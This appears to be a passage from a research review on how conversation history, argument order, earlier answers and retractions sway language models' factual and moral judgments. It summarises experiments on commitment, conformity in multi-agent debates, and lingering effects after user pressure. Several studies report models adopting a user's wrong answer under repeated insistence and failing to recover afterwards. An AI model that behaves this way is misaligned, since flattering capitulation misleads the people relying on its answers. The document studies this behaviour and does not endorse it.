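To measure the effect of an earlier answer, an experimenter needs the same conversation without that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. A second message gave another model's answer and supposed accuracy, and let the first model change its answer. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They left the first model's original answer in the transcript in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

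Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden from it and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

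A model can evidently check a recorded answer rather than just copy it. In another test, the model had to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers sometimes recorded the wrong number as its answer. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% when the transcript showed its real answer. A close moral question offers much less to check against, so a recorded verdict might have more influence there.

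Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, a Bayesian should keep any answer it is more than 70% sure of. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half of the time unless it was at least 96% sure. Even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched most answers it was less than 77% sure of. On average, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule when the first answer was hidden, and twice as much when it was visible. Agreeing advice changed its confidence by nearly the right amount.

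Commitment to an earlier answer raises the model's confidence in it, while overreaction to criticism lowers it. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was much too low when that answer was hidden and slightly too high when it was shown, so commitment more than offset the overreaction in this experiment. However, the questions were all factual, and the first answer was only a letter, given without reasons.

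### How one answer pulls on a different question

An earlier answer can also affect the answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this in 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A typical conversation asks whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the change in its second. The two conversations differed by exactly one token, so that token must have caused any difference. Armstrong calls the change the *coupling* between the answers, and measures it in log-odds:

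coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No".

Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the point for a first answer of "No" from the point for "Yes" gives a direction in that space. Armstrong averaged these directions over many questions to get one direction for each model.

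To test whether the coupling depends on this direction, Armstrong removed it, which researchers call *ablation*. If h is the list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and h·u is how far h extends along u, ablation replaces h with

h − (h·u − m)u,

where m is the average extent in ordinary text. Every token then has the same value along u, whatever the first answer was, and the rest of the list stays the same.

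Damaging a model at random might also break the coupling between its answers, so Armstrong ablated a random direction in the same layers as a control. This left 75% to 106% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to act as assistants. Ablating the shared direction left at most 17% in any model, at any level of confidence. The shared direction was the same for questions about foods, animals, activities and social groups, so the models don't seem to store a separate commitment for each topic.

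In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for most pairs of questions. This often doesn't fit the term "commitment", which suggests that a model's later answers will agree with its earlier ones. Some of this effect is reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. But the content of the questions can't explain why, in one Qwen3 model, the share of pairs in which the second answer followed the first rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt described the model as an assistant instead of a survey respondent.

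It is also unclear how much of this applies to moral advice. Armstrong built the direction from "Yes" and "No", and a model that tells the shopper the purchase "seems defensible" might record that position in some other way. Armstrong also found that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer "Yes" or "No". Even with the least damaging version of the method, ablating the direction changed at least a fifth of the answers to single questions in three small Qwen models.

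### Inertia and conformity in moral debates

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gives more direct evidence on moral verdicts. The researchers had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". They chose the disputes that had most divided Reddit commenters. Each debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

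In one format, the models answered in parallel and saw each other's verdicts only after each round. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of disputes when it debated Claude and 0.6% when it debated Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of disputes. These percentages include disputes on which the models agreed from the start. In the 464 disputes on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini first disagreed, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six and Gemini in about 412.

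In the other format, the models took turns, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 now looked easy to sway rather than stubborn. When Claude went first, the two agreed within one round almost 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. When neither could see the other's verdict, they had agreed on 66% of disputes, so Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than when judging alone. Gemini, like GPT-4.1, tended to adopt the first verdict it read.

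In debates among three models, the speaking order could change the verdict as well as how quickly the models agreed. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of debates ended with the poster being judged not at fault. This skew disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates two tendencies. *Inertia* is the tendency to repeat one's own last verdict, and *conformity* is the tendency to give verdicts that others have already given. Each possible verdict v gets a score:

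score(v) = the model's general preference for v + how far the dispute favours v + α × (1 if v was the model's own last verdict, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (number of times v came up in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (number of times v has come up in this round).

The higher the score, the more likely the verdict. The table gives α, γ₁ and γ₂ as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
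|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 had both the most inertia and the most conformity within a round. This would make sense if it tends to stick with whichever verdict appears first in the transcript. In a parallel debate, it gives its own verdict before reading any others, whereas when it speaks second, it reads another model's verdict first. DeepSeek V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but a verdict from another model in the same round halved the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one.

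The inertia figures probably overstate the effect of the earlier answer. A model may repeat a verdict because it rereads the same story and judges it the same way, which it would do even without seeing its first answer. The statistical analysis accounts for a model's general preferences and the facts of each dispute, but not for how a particular model views a particular dispute. Hiding the earlier answers, as in the latitude experiment, would have separated these effects, but the debates didn't include that condition. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each debate only once, with models that are now old and didn't reason before answering.

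### Early guesses that survive a clarification

A model's commitment to its earlier answer is easier to recognise as an error when the user says what they meant. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes this is a board meeting and writes the memo for a board. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem about a failed launch. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as if it were written for a board.

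They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks with this structure. The table shows how often the final answer succeeded for each of three ways of giving the model the same information.

| Model | Everything at once | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

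These results fit better with an early guess that keeps influencing the model's later answers than with a simple recency effect. A simple recency effect should have helped the clarification when it came last, but both models did worse in that order. Lin and colleagues don't rule out recency as part of the explanation.

The effect was worst in coding. When the ambiguous request came first, 24% of coding tasks succeeded, compared with 69% of writing tasks, and traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose. A program's later parts depend on its earlier ones, so a wrong assumption is hard to remove with a local edit. Advice to the shopper is more like writing, since the model can reverse a recommendation in one sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, including its own, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

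Only some replies do this damage. Li and colleagues, who replaced whole histories of replies with "Acknowledged", also tried replacing one reply at a time. They used 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it got all the information in one message. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result, but about 58% of replacements changed nothing. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often answered about as well with much of the history removed, and classified 36% of turns in real conversations as largely self-contained.

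None of these tasks involved a conflict of values, so the results carry over only loosely to moral advice.

### When the starting view predicts the change

For questions without an answer key, there is another way to look for commitment, which is to ask whether a model's changes of mind are predictable. Someone who is 60% sure that the shopper should buy, and who knows that more thought would make them 80% sure, already has grounds to be 80% sure now. A rational change of mind can go either way, but nobody should be able to predict its direction from the starting view. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*:

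expected later belief = current belief.

A belief can change a lot even when the average of its possible future values equals its current value. If further thought has a 60% chance of raising the belief from 0.6 to 0.8 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.3, the average is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They had another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of a model's reasoning and rate how strongly it supported a claim, from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line to many questions:

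change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, higher starting beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones. With a score of 0.1, the gap between beliefs that start at 0.3 and 0.7 grows on average from 0.4 to 0.44 after one step of reasoning.

When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on decisions about academic papers and 0.103 on value-laden questions from the Reddit forum Change My View. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking lowered the score on forecasts but not on value questions. The pattern was less clear when two copies of a model debated each other, and only 4 of 18 scores on the value questions were statistically significant.

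Errors in the ratings probably don't explain the positive scores, because if the judge rates a starting belief too high, the later change will look too low, which lowers the slope. But the scores could partly reflect style. A model that begins cautiously and ends with a firm conclusion would get a positive score even if its view never changed. At least on forecasts, though, style doesn't seem to be the only cause, because scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions.

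Order can matter here because the first argument can help set the model's starting view. If that argument tips the model slightly toward buying, and further reasoning tends to strengthen whatever view the model starts with, the small advantage can grow. He et al. didn't test this directly, since the models received no new arguments while they reasoned.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, did add new evidence, in logic puzzles about invented things with names like "Atool", so that models couldn't rely on memorised facts. A puzzle might state that Atools normally have some property, and later that one particular Atool is an exception. After each new fact, the model says whether a conclusion still holds, and a program works out the right answer. The researchers looked at turns that followed a "yes" from the model and compared its accuracy when the new fact supported the conclusion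 with its accuracy when the fact defeated it:

bias gap = accuracy on supporting facts − accuracy on defeating facts.

Seventeen of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type showed a statistically significant bias. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, 0.94, on puzzles about default rules, where it answered correctly after only 3.5% of defeating facts. Gemma 4 31B's gap was 0.09. Qwen3-32B's gap was 0.67 without extended reasoning and 0.01 with it.

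Some models labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but still didn't change their answer. GPT-5 mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts this way, but gave the right answer after only 20% of them. In ordinary speech, a fact can weaken a case without defeating it, so the models may have been applying a looser standard than the one used in the puzzles. Asking about the fact's effect before asking whether the conclusion held raised Qwen3-32B's gap from 0.67 to 0.82, and one Gemma 4 model's from zero to 0.26.

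Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, but the earlier "yes" may not have caused the errors. A model that answers "yes" to everything would have a gap of 1, because "yes" is always right after a supporting fact and always wrong after a defeating one. Deleting the earlier answer and asking again would show how much of the gap comes from the model's commitment to that answer.

Reasoning seems to help less with moral verdicts than the result for Qwen3-32B might suggest. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on their Reddit disputes, and changes such as asking for the explanation before the verdict still flipped 19.4% of verdicts, close to the 22% to 28% they found for similar changes in their main experiment.

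### Question-order audits and saturation

Survey researchers have studied the effect of one answer on the next for decades. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed one about Al Gore. For Gore, the figures were 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, builds a test for language models on a regularity in such data. Although the individual ratings changed, the share of people who gave the two politicians different answers was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The *QQ equality* (short for "quantum question", after the theory that predicted it) holds that this share is the same in both orders:

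q = P(answers differ, A asked first) − P(answers differ, B asked first) = 0.

Human answers come close to this in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. The equality doesn't require anything quantum, however. Kang shows that plain repetition can also produce it. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question afresh. If a and b are the chances of a "yes" to A and B when each comes first, the two answers differ with probability

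(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b],

which is the same in both orders. Yet the order still affects the individual answers, because the chance of a "yes" to B changes by r(a − b) when B comes second. With r = 0.4, Gore's rating would fall from 68% to about 61% and Clinton's would rise from 50% to about 57%, close to what Gallup found. The same rule predicts that 30% of people would give different answers, which is too high, so it can't be the whole story for humans.

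The audit could in principle show whether a language model's commitment is lopsided, for example if a "yes" is more likely to repeat than a "no". Kang asks question A and reads the probability of each answer. Kang then splits the conversation into two branches, recording the model's answer as "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and asks question B in both. Weighting each branch by the probability of its first answer gives the probability of every pair of answers. Kang then repeats the procedure with B first.

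Kang tried this on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, using 18 pairs of questions, and found what the paper calls *saturation*. For 17 of the pairs, most of the measured probabilities were above 99% or below 1%. A saturated model gives the same answer almost every time, so q mostly reflects whether that answer flips, whereas a survey of people gives a spread of answers whose shape can reveal how one answer affects the next. For one pair, q was 0.98, meaning that the two answers nearly always differed in one order and nearly always matched in the other. Swapping the A and B labels on the options also changed the test result for 4 of 13 pairs. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent didn't help much, since 7 of 8 pairs were still saturated.

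So such an audit has to check the spread of answers before interpreting q. Saturation matters for Armstrong's results too, because about two thirds of the instruction-tuned models' second answers were at least 99% certain without any earlier answer. At that level, log-odds can change a great deal while the answer stays the same; a rise from 99% to 99.9%, for example, multiplies the odds by about ten. Ablation worked just as well where the models were less certain, so the mechanism seems real, but coupling in log-odds doesn't measure how often the advice to a user would change.

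### Separating commitment from recency

In the DeepMind study of moral dilemmas, models leaned toward the last argument when they had replied between arguments. A tendency to stick to earlier answers should favor the first argument, because it draws the first reply. The result is compatible with that tendency because the study measured only the net effect, and a stronger preference for the latest argument could have outweighed it.

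Suppose that presenting an argument last adds r to the log-odds of the verdict it supports, and that a recorded reply adds c to the log-odds of the verdict it favours. If the arguments are otherwise equally strong, the log-odds that the model advises buying are as follows.

| | First reply favours buying | First reply opposes buying |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for buying comes last | r + c | r − c |
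| Argument against buying comes last | −r + c | −r − c |

In a natural conversation, the model's first reply usually leans toward the only argument it has heard, so the conversation tends to end up in the top right or bottom left cell. The difference between the two orders is then 2(r − c). An odds ratio of 1.6 in favour of the last argument corresponds to a difference of about 0.47. This could mean that r is 0.235 and commitment has no effect, or that r is 1.235 and c is 1, in which case both effects are strong and nearly cancel.

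Commitment could even strengthen the recency effect. In the DeepMind study, the replies to the second argument already leaned toward it, and a model that sticks to its latest position would preserve that lean. The first reply may also have been too mild to count as a commitment, since the model was commenting on one side of a dilemma rather than choosing between two latitudes.

An experiment could separate r from c by filling all four cells. The researchers would write the first reply themselves and pair each verdict with each order of the arguments. They would put the second argument and the final question in the same message, so that no second reply could interfere. Comparing the rows would give the effect of order, and comparing the columns would give the effect of the reply. In two cells the reply goes against the argument it answers, so it would need natural wording, such as "I see the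 problem, but I would still buy them." Another version could attribute the same words to a friend of the shopper. If the effect stayed the same, the model would be following any verdict already in the conversation, not specifically its own, as GPT-4.1 seemed to do in the Berkeley debates.

An easier first step would be to rerun the DeepMind conversations with every model reply replaced by "Noted". If commitment to the first reply has been reducing the recency effect, the effect should grow. If the second reply has been reinforcing the recency effect, it should shrink.

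## Whether a position returns after pressure is withdrawn or answered

When a user withdraws a claim in a chat, the claim stays in the transcript, along with any answer the model gave because of it. The *loop test* measures how much influence remains. An experimenter records the model's position, applies an influence, withdraws or answers it, and records the position again.

The first reading should come from a separate, clean conversation, because an answer recorded at the start of the same conversation could affect the answer at the end. If w is the answer that the user argued for, the *hysteresis gap* is

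gap = P(w after recovery) − P(w in a clean conversation).

Suppose a model advises the shopper against buying with probability 0.3. She says that the charity's main donor boycotts the store, and the probability rises to 0.9. She then says that this was a mix-up, and it falls to 0.45. The probability is still 0.15 above where it started, so the retraction undid three quarters of the 0.6 rise.

### What a sound reasoner should do

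A bare retraction takes back a claim without adding a reason on either side. If the reasoner fully believes the retraction, it should cancel the claim's effect and leave a gap of zero, as should the correction of the newspaper report about sweatshops.

A small gap can be rational if the retraction is in doubt. Suppose the shopper would give buying a probability of 50% without the boycott and 20% with it. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the retraction is mistaken, she should end up at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 44%. Psychologists call the lasting effect of retracted misinformation on people's beliefs the *continued influence effect*. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* argues that this effect can be rational, depending on how reliable the two sources are and whether one depends on the other. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor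 Desai, Pilditch and Madsen, 2020) reports that many participants accepted the assumptions that make it rational, but very few could carry out the full update.

Moral arguments complicate the test. Suppose the shopper gives the sweatshop argument and then says, "Forget that, I was only playing devil's advocate." She has said that she doesn't hold the view, but she has given no new information about how the workers are treated. The argument is as good as before, so a model that drops it gives her word too much weight. The gap should be zero after someone withdraws a factual report, a wish or plain insistence, but not necessarily after they withdraw an argument that never depended on their word.

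A counterargument adds a reason, so it should move the model by as much as that reason warrants. If the sweatshop argument halves the odds of buying, and a reply about what the workers would otherwise earn multiplies them by 1.5, even odds become 0.75, or a probability of 43%, and the model should not return to 50%. The right comparison is with a conversation that contains both arguments in the other order, rather than one that contains neither. An undercutting defeater, such as proof that the goods came from somewhere else, should return the model fully to its original position.

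People don't meet this standard even in simple cases. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026), in *Retractions*, asked participants whether a "truth ball" in a box was blue or yellow. The box also held equal numbers of blue and yellow "noise balls". After seeing some draws, participants either saw another ball or learned whether an earlier one had been noise. Learning that a blue ball was noise should change the odds exactly as much as drawing a yellow one, but on average beliefs moved about 50% less. The result held when participants gave a judgment only at the end of each round, so commitment to an earlier answer can't fully explain it. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that retractions are harder to process because they are informative only when combined with the evidence they cancel.

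### Resets, retractions and deleted histories

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran the loop test on seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test used 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many fields, giving 14 model-benchmark pairs.

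For each question, Shnaidman picked a wrong answer in advance. The user first suggested it might be right, then was "pretty sure", and finally called it definitely correct. The model answered each time. The user then asked the model to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge only. Shnaidman read the probability of each option directly from the model, so random sampling did not affect the measurements.

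In clean conversations, the models gave the chosen wrong answer an average probability of 0.101. After the pressure and the reset, the average was 0.404, a mean gap of 0.303. When neutral reminders to be factual replaced the pressure in conversations of the same length, the gap was −0.007.

The residue was much larger on MMLU-Pro, where the gap was between 0.18 and 0.73 for every model, than on TruthfulQA, where it was within 0.06 of zero for four of the seven. The models got only 27% to 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions right in clean conversations, so the residue may be larger when a model is less sure of the answer. If so, close moral questions could be especially vulnerable. But knowing the answer didn't always prevent it. After the reset, Mistral 7B got wrong 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly in a clean conversation.

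Shnaidman then compared several ways of undoing the pressure.

| What followed the pressure | Is the pressure still in the transcript? | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Request to ignore the earlier preference | Yes | 2 |
| User says the claim was wrong | Yes | 2 |
| Developer's instructions warn about incorrect pressure | Yes | 2 |
| Request to verify the answer internally | Yes | 3 |
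| Neutral summary replaces the history | No | 11 |
| Restated task, with user claims excluded | No | 12 |
| Deletion of the whole history | No | 14 |
| Deletion of everything except the reset request | No | 14 |

A pair counted as restored only if it passed five tests, including a gap of at most 0.025 in either direction and an accuracy no more than one percentage point below the clean level. This standard was strict enough that Qwen2.5 7B failed it on TruthfulQA after the ordinary reset despite a gap of only 0.011, because its accuracy had dropped from 70% to about 67%. The reset had still cut the probability of the wrong answer from 0.93 to 0.11, so resets could have a large effect even though few pairs counted as restored.

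Deleting the whole history necessarily restored clean behaviour, since only the clean prompt remained. The summary also restored it in most pairs. It stated that the conversation had covered some of the options and that no user claim counted as verified evidence, but it didn't name the wrong answer.

The user's first, tentative suggestion that the answer "might be" right accounted for more than half of the residue in five pairs with large gaps. When Shnaidman removed the user's messages in stages, the mean gap fell from 0.462 with all the pressure in place to 0.408 without the strongest message, 0.278 with only the first suggestion, and 0.001 with no pressure.

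Trusted evidence worked well without any deletion. When the final message included a block of evidence for the right answer, accuracy across all 14 pairs was 0.929, compared with 0.368 after an ordinary reset. The share of questions on which the model still chose the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. However, Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmark's own answers, and it raised accuracy above where the models started. On MMLU-Pro, they reached 90%, about twice the best clean score. The experiment therefore shows that good evidence can outweigh the residue, but it doesn't show that the evidence removes it.

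### What the controls rule out

To find out what it was about the pressure that lingered, Shnaidman changed what came before the reset.

| Before the reset | Mean hysteresis gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.002 |
| Neutral conversation of equal length | −0.007 |
| The wrong answer as a quoted claim that is not evidence | 0.046 |
| The wrong answer, described as unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A remark that some people mention the wrong answer | 0.165 |
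| Three rounds of pressure | 0.303 |

The length of the conversation clearly doesn't explain the effect. Merely mentioning an answer explains a fairly large part of it, but not all, since one neutral remark left a gap more than half as large as three rounds of pressure did. The models even became more likely to choose an answer after reading that it was incorrect, which is unsound reasoning.

A user's repeated confidence doesn't make the answers worse by itself either. When the user insisted on the right answer instead, the models gave it an average probability of 0.755 after the reset. The residue appeared even for the wrong answers that the models found least plausible, whose average probability rose from 0.0001 in a clean conversation to 0.23 after the pressure and reset.

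To check whether the model was simply repeating a letter, Shnaidman listed the same options under shuffled letters after the reset, so that an answer that had been B might now be D. This test used only Qwen2.5 1.5B. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict (22.8% compared with 22.4% on TruthfulQA, and 11.8% compared with 11.1% on MMLU-Pro). It chose the user's wrong answer under its new letter 55% of the time on TruthfulQA and 60% on MMLU-Pro. The residue therefore follows the answer's content. Before the shuffle, the model had chosen the wrong answer 73% and 81% of the time, so the letter may still have helped when it pointed to the same option.

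These controls can't separate the effect of the user's claims from the effect of the model's own replies. Under pressure, the model often gave the wrong answer itself, and those replies stayed in the transcript. The conversations with a mere mention contained only a fixed acknowledgement. Some of the difference between 0.165 and 0.303 could therefore come from the model's commitment to its earlier answers.

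### Newer models and the model's own wrong answer

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) used questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A user pressed for a false answer up to four times, stopping as soon as the model adopted it. The researchers then continued the conversation from that point in different ways.

Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like Shnaidman's models. It returned to the right answer in 16 of 46 cases with the full history, and in 42 when the history contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgement. The same comparison showed no reliable difference for the newer Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek models. Six larger models, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, gave the right answer in 79 of 87 cases with the history and 75 of 87 in a fresh conversation. Hysteresis on factual questions is evidently not universal. But these models already knew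 the answers fairly well, whereas Shnaidman also included questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

A separate set of 126 cases from five small models shows the role of the model's own reply more clearly. With the full history, 68 final answers were correct. Replacing the user's last push with neutral text, while keeping the model's false answer, raised this to 78. Deleting the whole last exchange raised it to 96. The larger gain came when the model's false answer was removed too, which suggests that much of the remaining effect came from that answer.

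A model can abandon the wrong answer without returning to the right one. Of the 58 responses that were not correct with the full history, only 20 endorsed the false answer, while 36 hedged or declined to answer. Shnaidman's multiple-choice format couldn't record such partial recovery.

Dutta and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the reason for a correction or just to the user's latest claim. After three models had adopted a false answer, a true correction without evidence restored the right answer in 108 of 115 cases. When the user's correction was false but came with verified evidence for the true answer, the models answered correctly in only 24 of 115 cases. This makes Shnaidman's result for trusted evidence less reassuring, because the evidence and the user's request supported the same answer there, and a model that returns to its original position after a correction may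 just be agreeing with the user again.

There is less evidence on larger commercial models. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o faced the same pressure for ten turns after making a correct medical decision. Bare disagreement caused the most reversals (22.7%), but they usually lasted about one turn. Naming a specific wrong answer caused fewer reversals, but they lasted longer and left the lowest final accuracy, at 84.1%. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that behaviour carried over from earlier turns in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 much as it did in open models. The carryover was strongest for refusals and disappeared when the conversation was inconsistent. Neither result comes from a full loop test, so it isn't clear how far current frontier models return to their original position after a retraction, especially on moral questions.

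### Old statements that regain influence

A user can also replace an earlier statement without any argument, for example by changing a booking. The model should then follow only the new statement. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied such changes in eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using dialogues in which users search for things like hotels and restaurants.

One experiment measured how much a model relied on a statement by blocking later tokens from attending to it and recording how the odds between the old and new values changed. Right after an update, all eight models relied more on the new statement. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four relied more on the old statement.

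This doesn't necessarily mean that the models went back to the old value. For example, blocking the first mention of the new value will matter less if later turns repeat it. But old statements did cause some errors. When Qwen 7B and Llama 8B searched for an outdated value, blocking the outdated statement corrected 17 of Qwen's 28 errors and 47 of Llama's 121. Blocking other text corrected only 7% to 11%.

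The models took some account of the update. Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues in which the same value appeared in the same place but was still current in only one of the two. Blocking the model's access to that value lowered its relative support for the value by an average of 14.7 log-probability units when the value was current and 6.3 when it was out of date. Some drop is unavoidable in both cases, since a model is less likely to produce a value it can't access. Larger models were often better at choosing the current value. In another set of paired dialogues, Llama 70B chose correctly in both dialogues for 72% of pairs, and Qwen 7B for 3%.

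These dialogues involve booking details, not opinions, but a shopper who corrects her budget and asks for advice several messages later relies on the model having the same ability.

### Changes that last through unrelated exchanges

If a good argument has changed a model's position, the position should stay changed after the conversation moves to another topic and returns, because changing the topic neither withdraws the argument nor answers it.

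Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a changed stance persists, using 56 pairs of opposing claims that have no correct answer, such as whether social media platforms should be liable for what users post. A model chose a side, read an argument for the other side and chose again. It then answered eight unrelated questions before making a final choice. The table shows how often a changed stance persisted or faded, with no persuasion tactic and with five tactics, including logical appeals, evidence and expert authority.

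| Model | Persisted, no tactic | Persisted, with a tactic | Faded, no tactic | Faded, with a tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52% | 63–69% | 29% | 21–24% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33% | 42–46% | 6% | 3–7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 66–81% | 1% | 0–1% |

Appeals to authority and evidence produced the most lasting changes in the GPT and Mistral models. But lasting changes were so common without any tactic that persuasion can explain only part of the persistence. Llama changed its stance and kept the new one more often without a tactic than with any tactic, so its first answer probably didn't reflect a stable view.

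When GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance, it returned to its original view after eight trivia questions in about a quarter of the cases where a tactic was used and more than a third of those where none was. These returns are harder to defend than keeping the new stance, since the trivia gave the model no reason to change back. A developer who saw only the first and last answers might mistake them for resistance to persuasion. The changes that persisted aren't evidence of hysteresis, because nobody took back the arguments.

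Jeong and colleagues also tested whether persuasion on one topic changes how an agent carries out an unrelated task, an effect they call *persuasion propagation*. Agents averaged 96 seconds researching a topic on the web after a persuasive conversation, compared with 61 seconds after a neutral one with the same number of turns. With no added conversation they averaged 83 seconds, so much of the difference may come from the neutral conversation making agents faster. Web activity also rose after persuasion whether or not the agent had changed its stance. A change in an agent's later behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it still holds a view it was persuaded to adopt.

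## Whether different routes lead to different value positions

Most of the experiments so far ask a model about the case that the user has been discussing. Tennant and colleagues found that the order of the arguments can reverse the advice on such a case, but one verdict reveals little about what the model would say about other cases. A different route through the same arguments could have any of these effects:

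| What changes | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| The verdict on one case | The model advises the shopper to buy the cheap goods after one route and not to buy them after another |
| The priority among values | On new cases, such as a school choosing a uniform supplier, the model sides with the workers more often after one route |
| The readiness to be moved | The same new argument changes the model's advice more after one route than after another |

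The route a conversation takes can change a model's verdict on a close case without changing how the model treats new cases. Two routes can also lead to the same verdict but leave the model with different priorities, or make it respond differently to the next argument.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test would present a fixed set of arguments by several routes and end every route with the same new questions. For example, an experimenter could write four arguments for buying the goods and four against, and keep their wording the same throughout. One route would present all eight in one message, another would give one side's whole case and then the other's, and a third would alternate between the sides, with an unrelated exchange about the weather in the middle.

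At the end of each conversation, the experimenter would ask each new question in a separate copy of the transcript, so that no answer could affect the next. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, earlier answers to the healthcare questions may have affected later ones.

The new cases have to show which value decided the answer. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether models act on their own moral judgment. In its main set of scenarios, the option that followed a rule was almost always also the less harmful one, so a model that chose it might have been following the rule or avoiding harm. The study therefore added 264 scenarios in which following the rule hurts someone. A test based on the shopper would likewise need cases in which the workers' interests conflict with a charity's needs, and others in which they conflict with honesty or loyalty. Such a test could include the pairs of moral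 violations used by Wasson and colleagues, with each pair presented in both orders.

Some questions should require the model to act. For example, it might get a budget, a list of suppliers and a tool for placing orders on behalf of another charity. If it says the workers matter more but orders the cheapest goods, its stated value position differs from the one it acts on.

The experimenter also needs a control conversation of the same length with no arguments in it, because *Model vs. User* (2026) found that the values models expressed in trade-offs changed over a conversation even when nobody was steering them.

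Finally, the experimenter has to run every route more than once. Let x be the model's score on a new dilemma after one run of the first route, and x′ its score after another run of the same route. Let y and y′ be the same for the second route. If the runs are independent, then

average of (x − y)² − ½ [average of (x − x′)² + average of (y − y′)²] = (mean of x − mean of y)².

Half of the expression in square brackets is the noise floor. Suppose the average squared difference is 0.05 between the routes and 0.04 between reruns of the same route. The remaining 0.01 corresponds to a typical shift of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model writes its replies live, each rerun has to start from the first message, because the replies also vary by chance.

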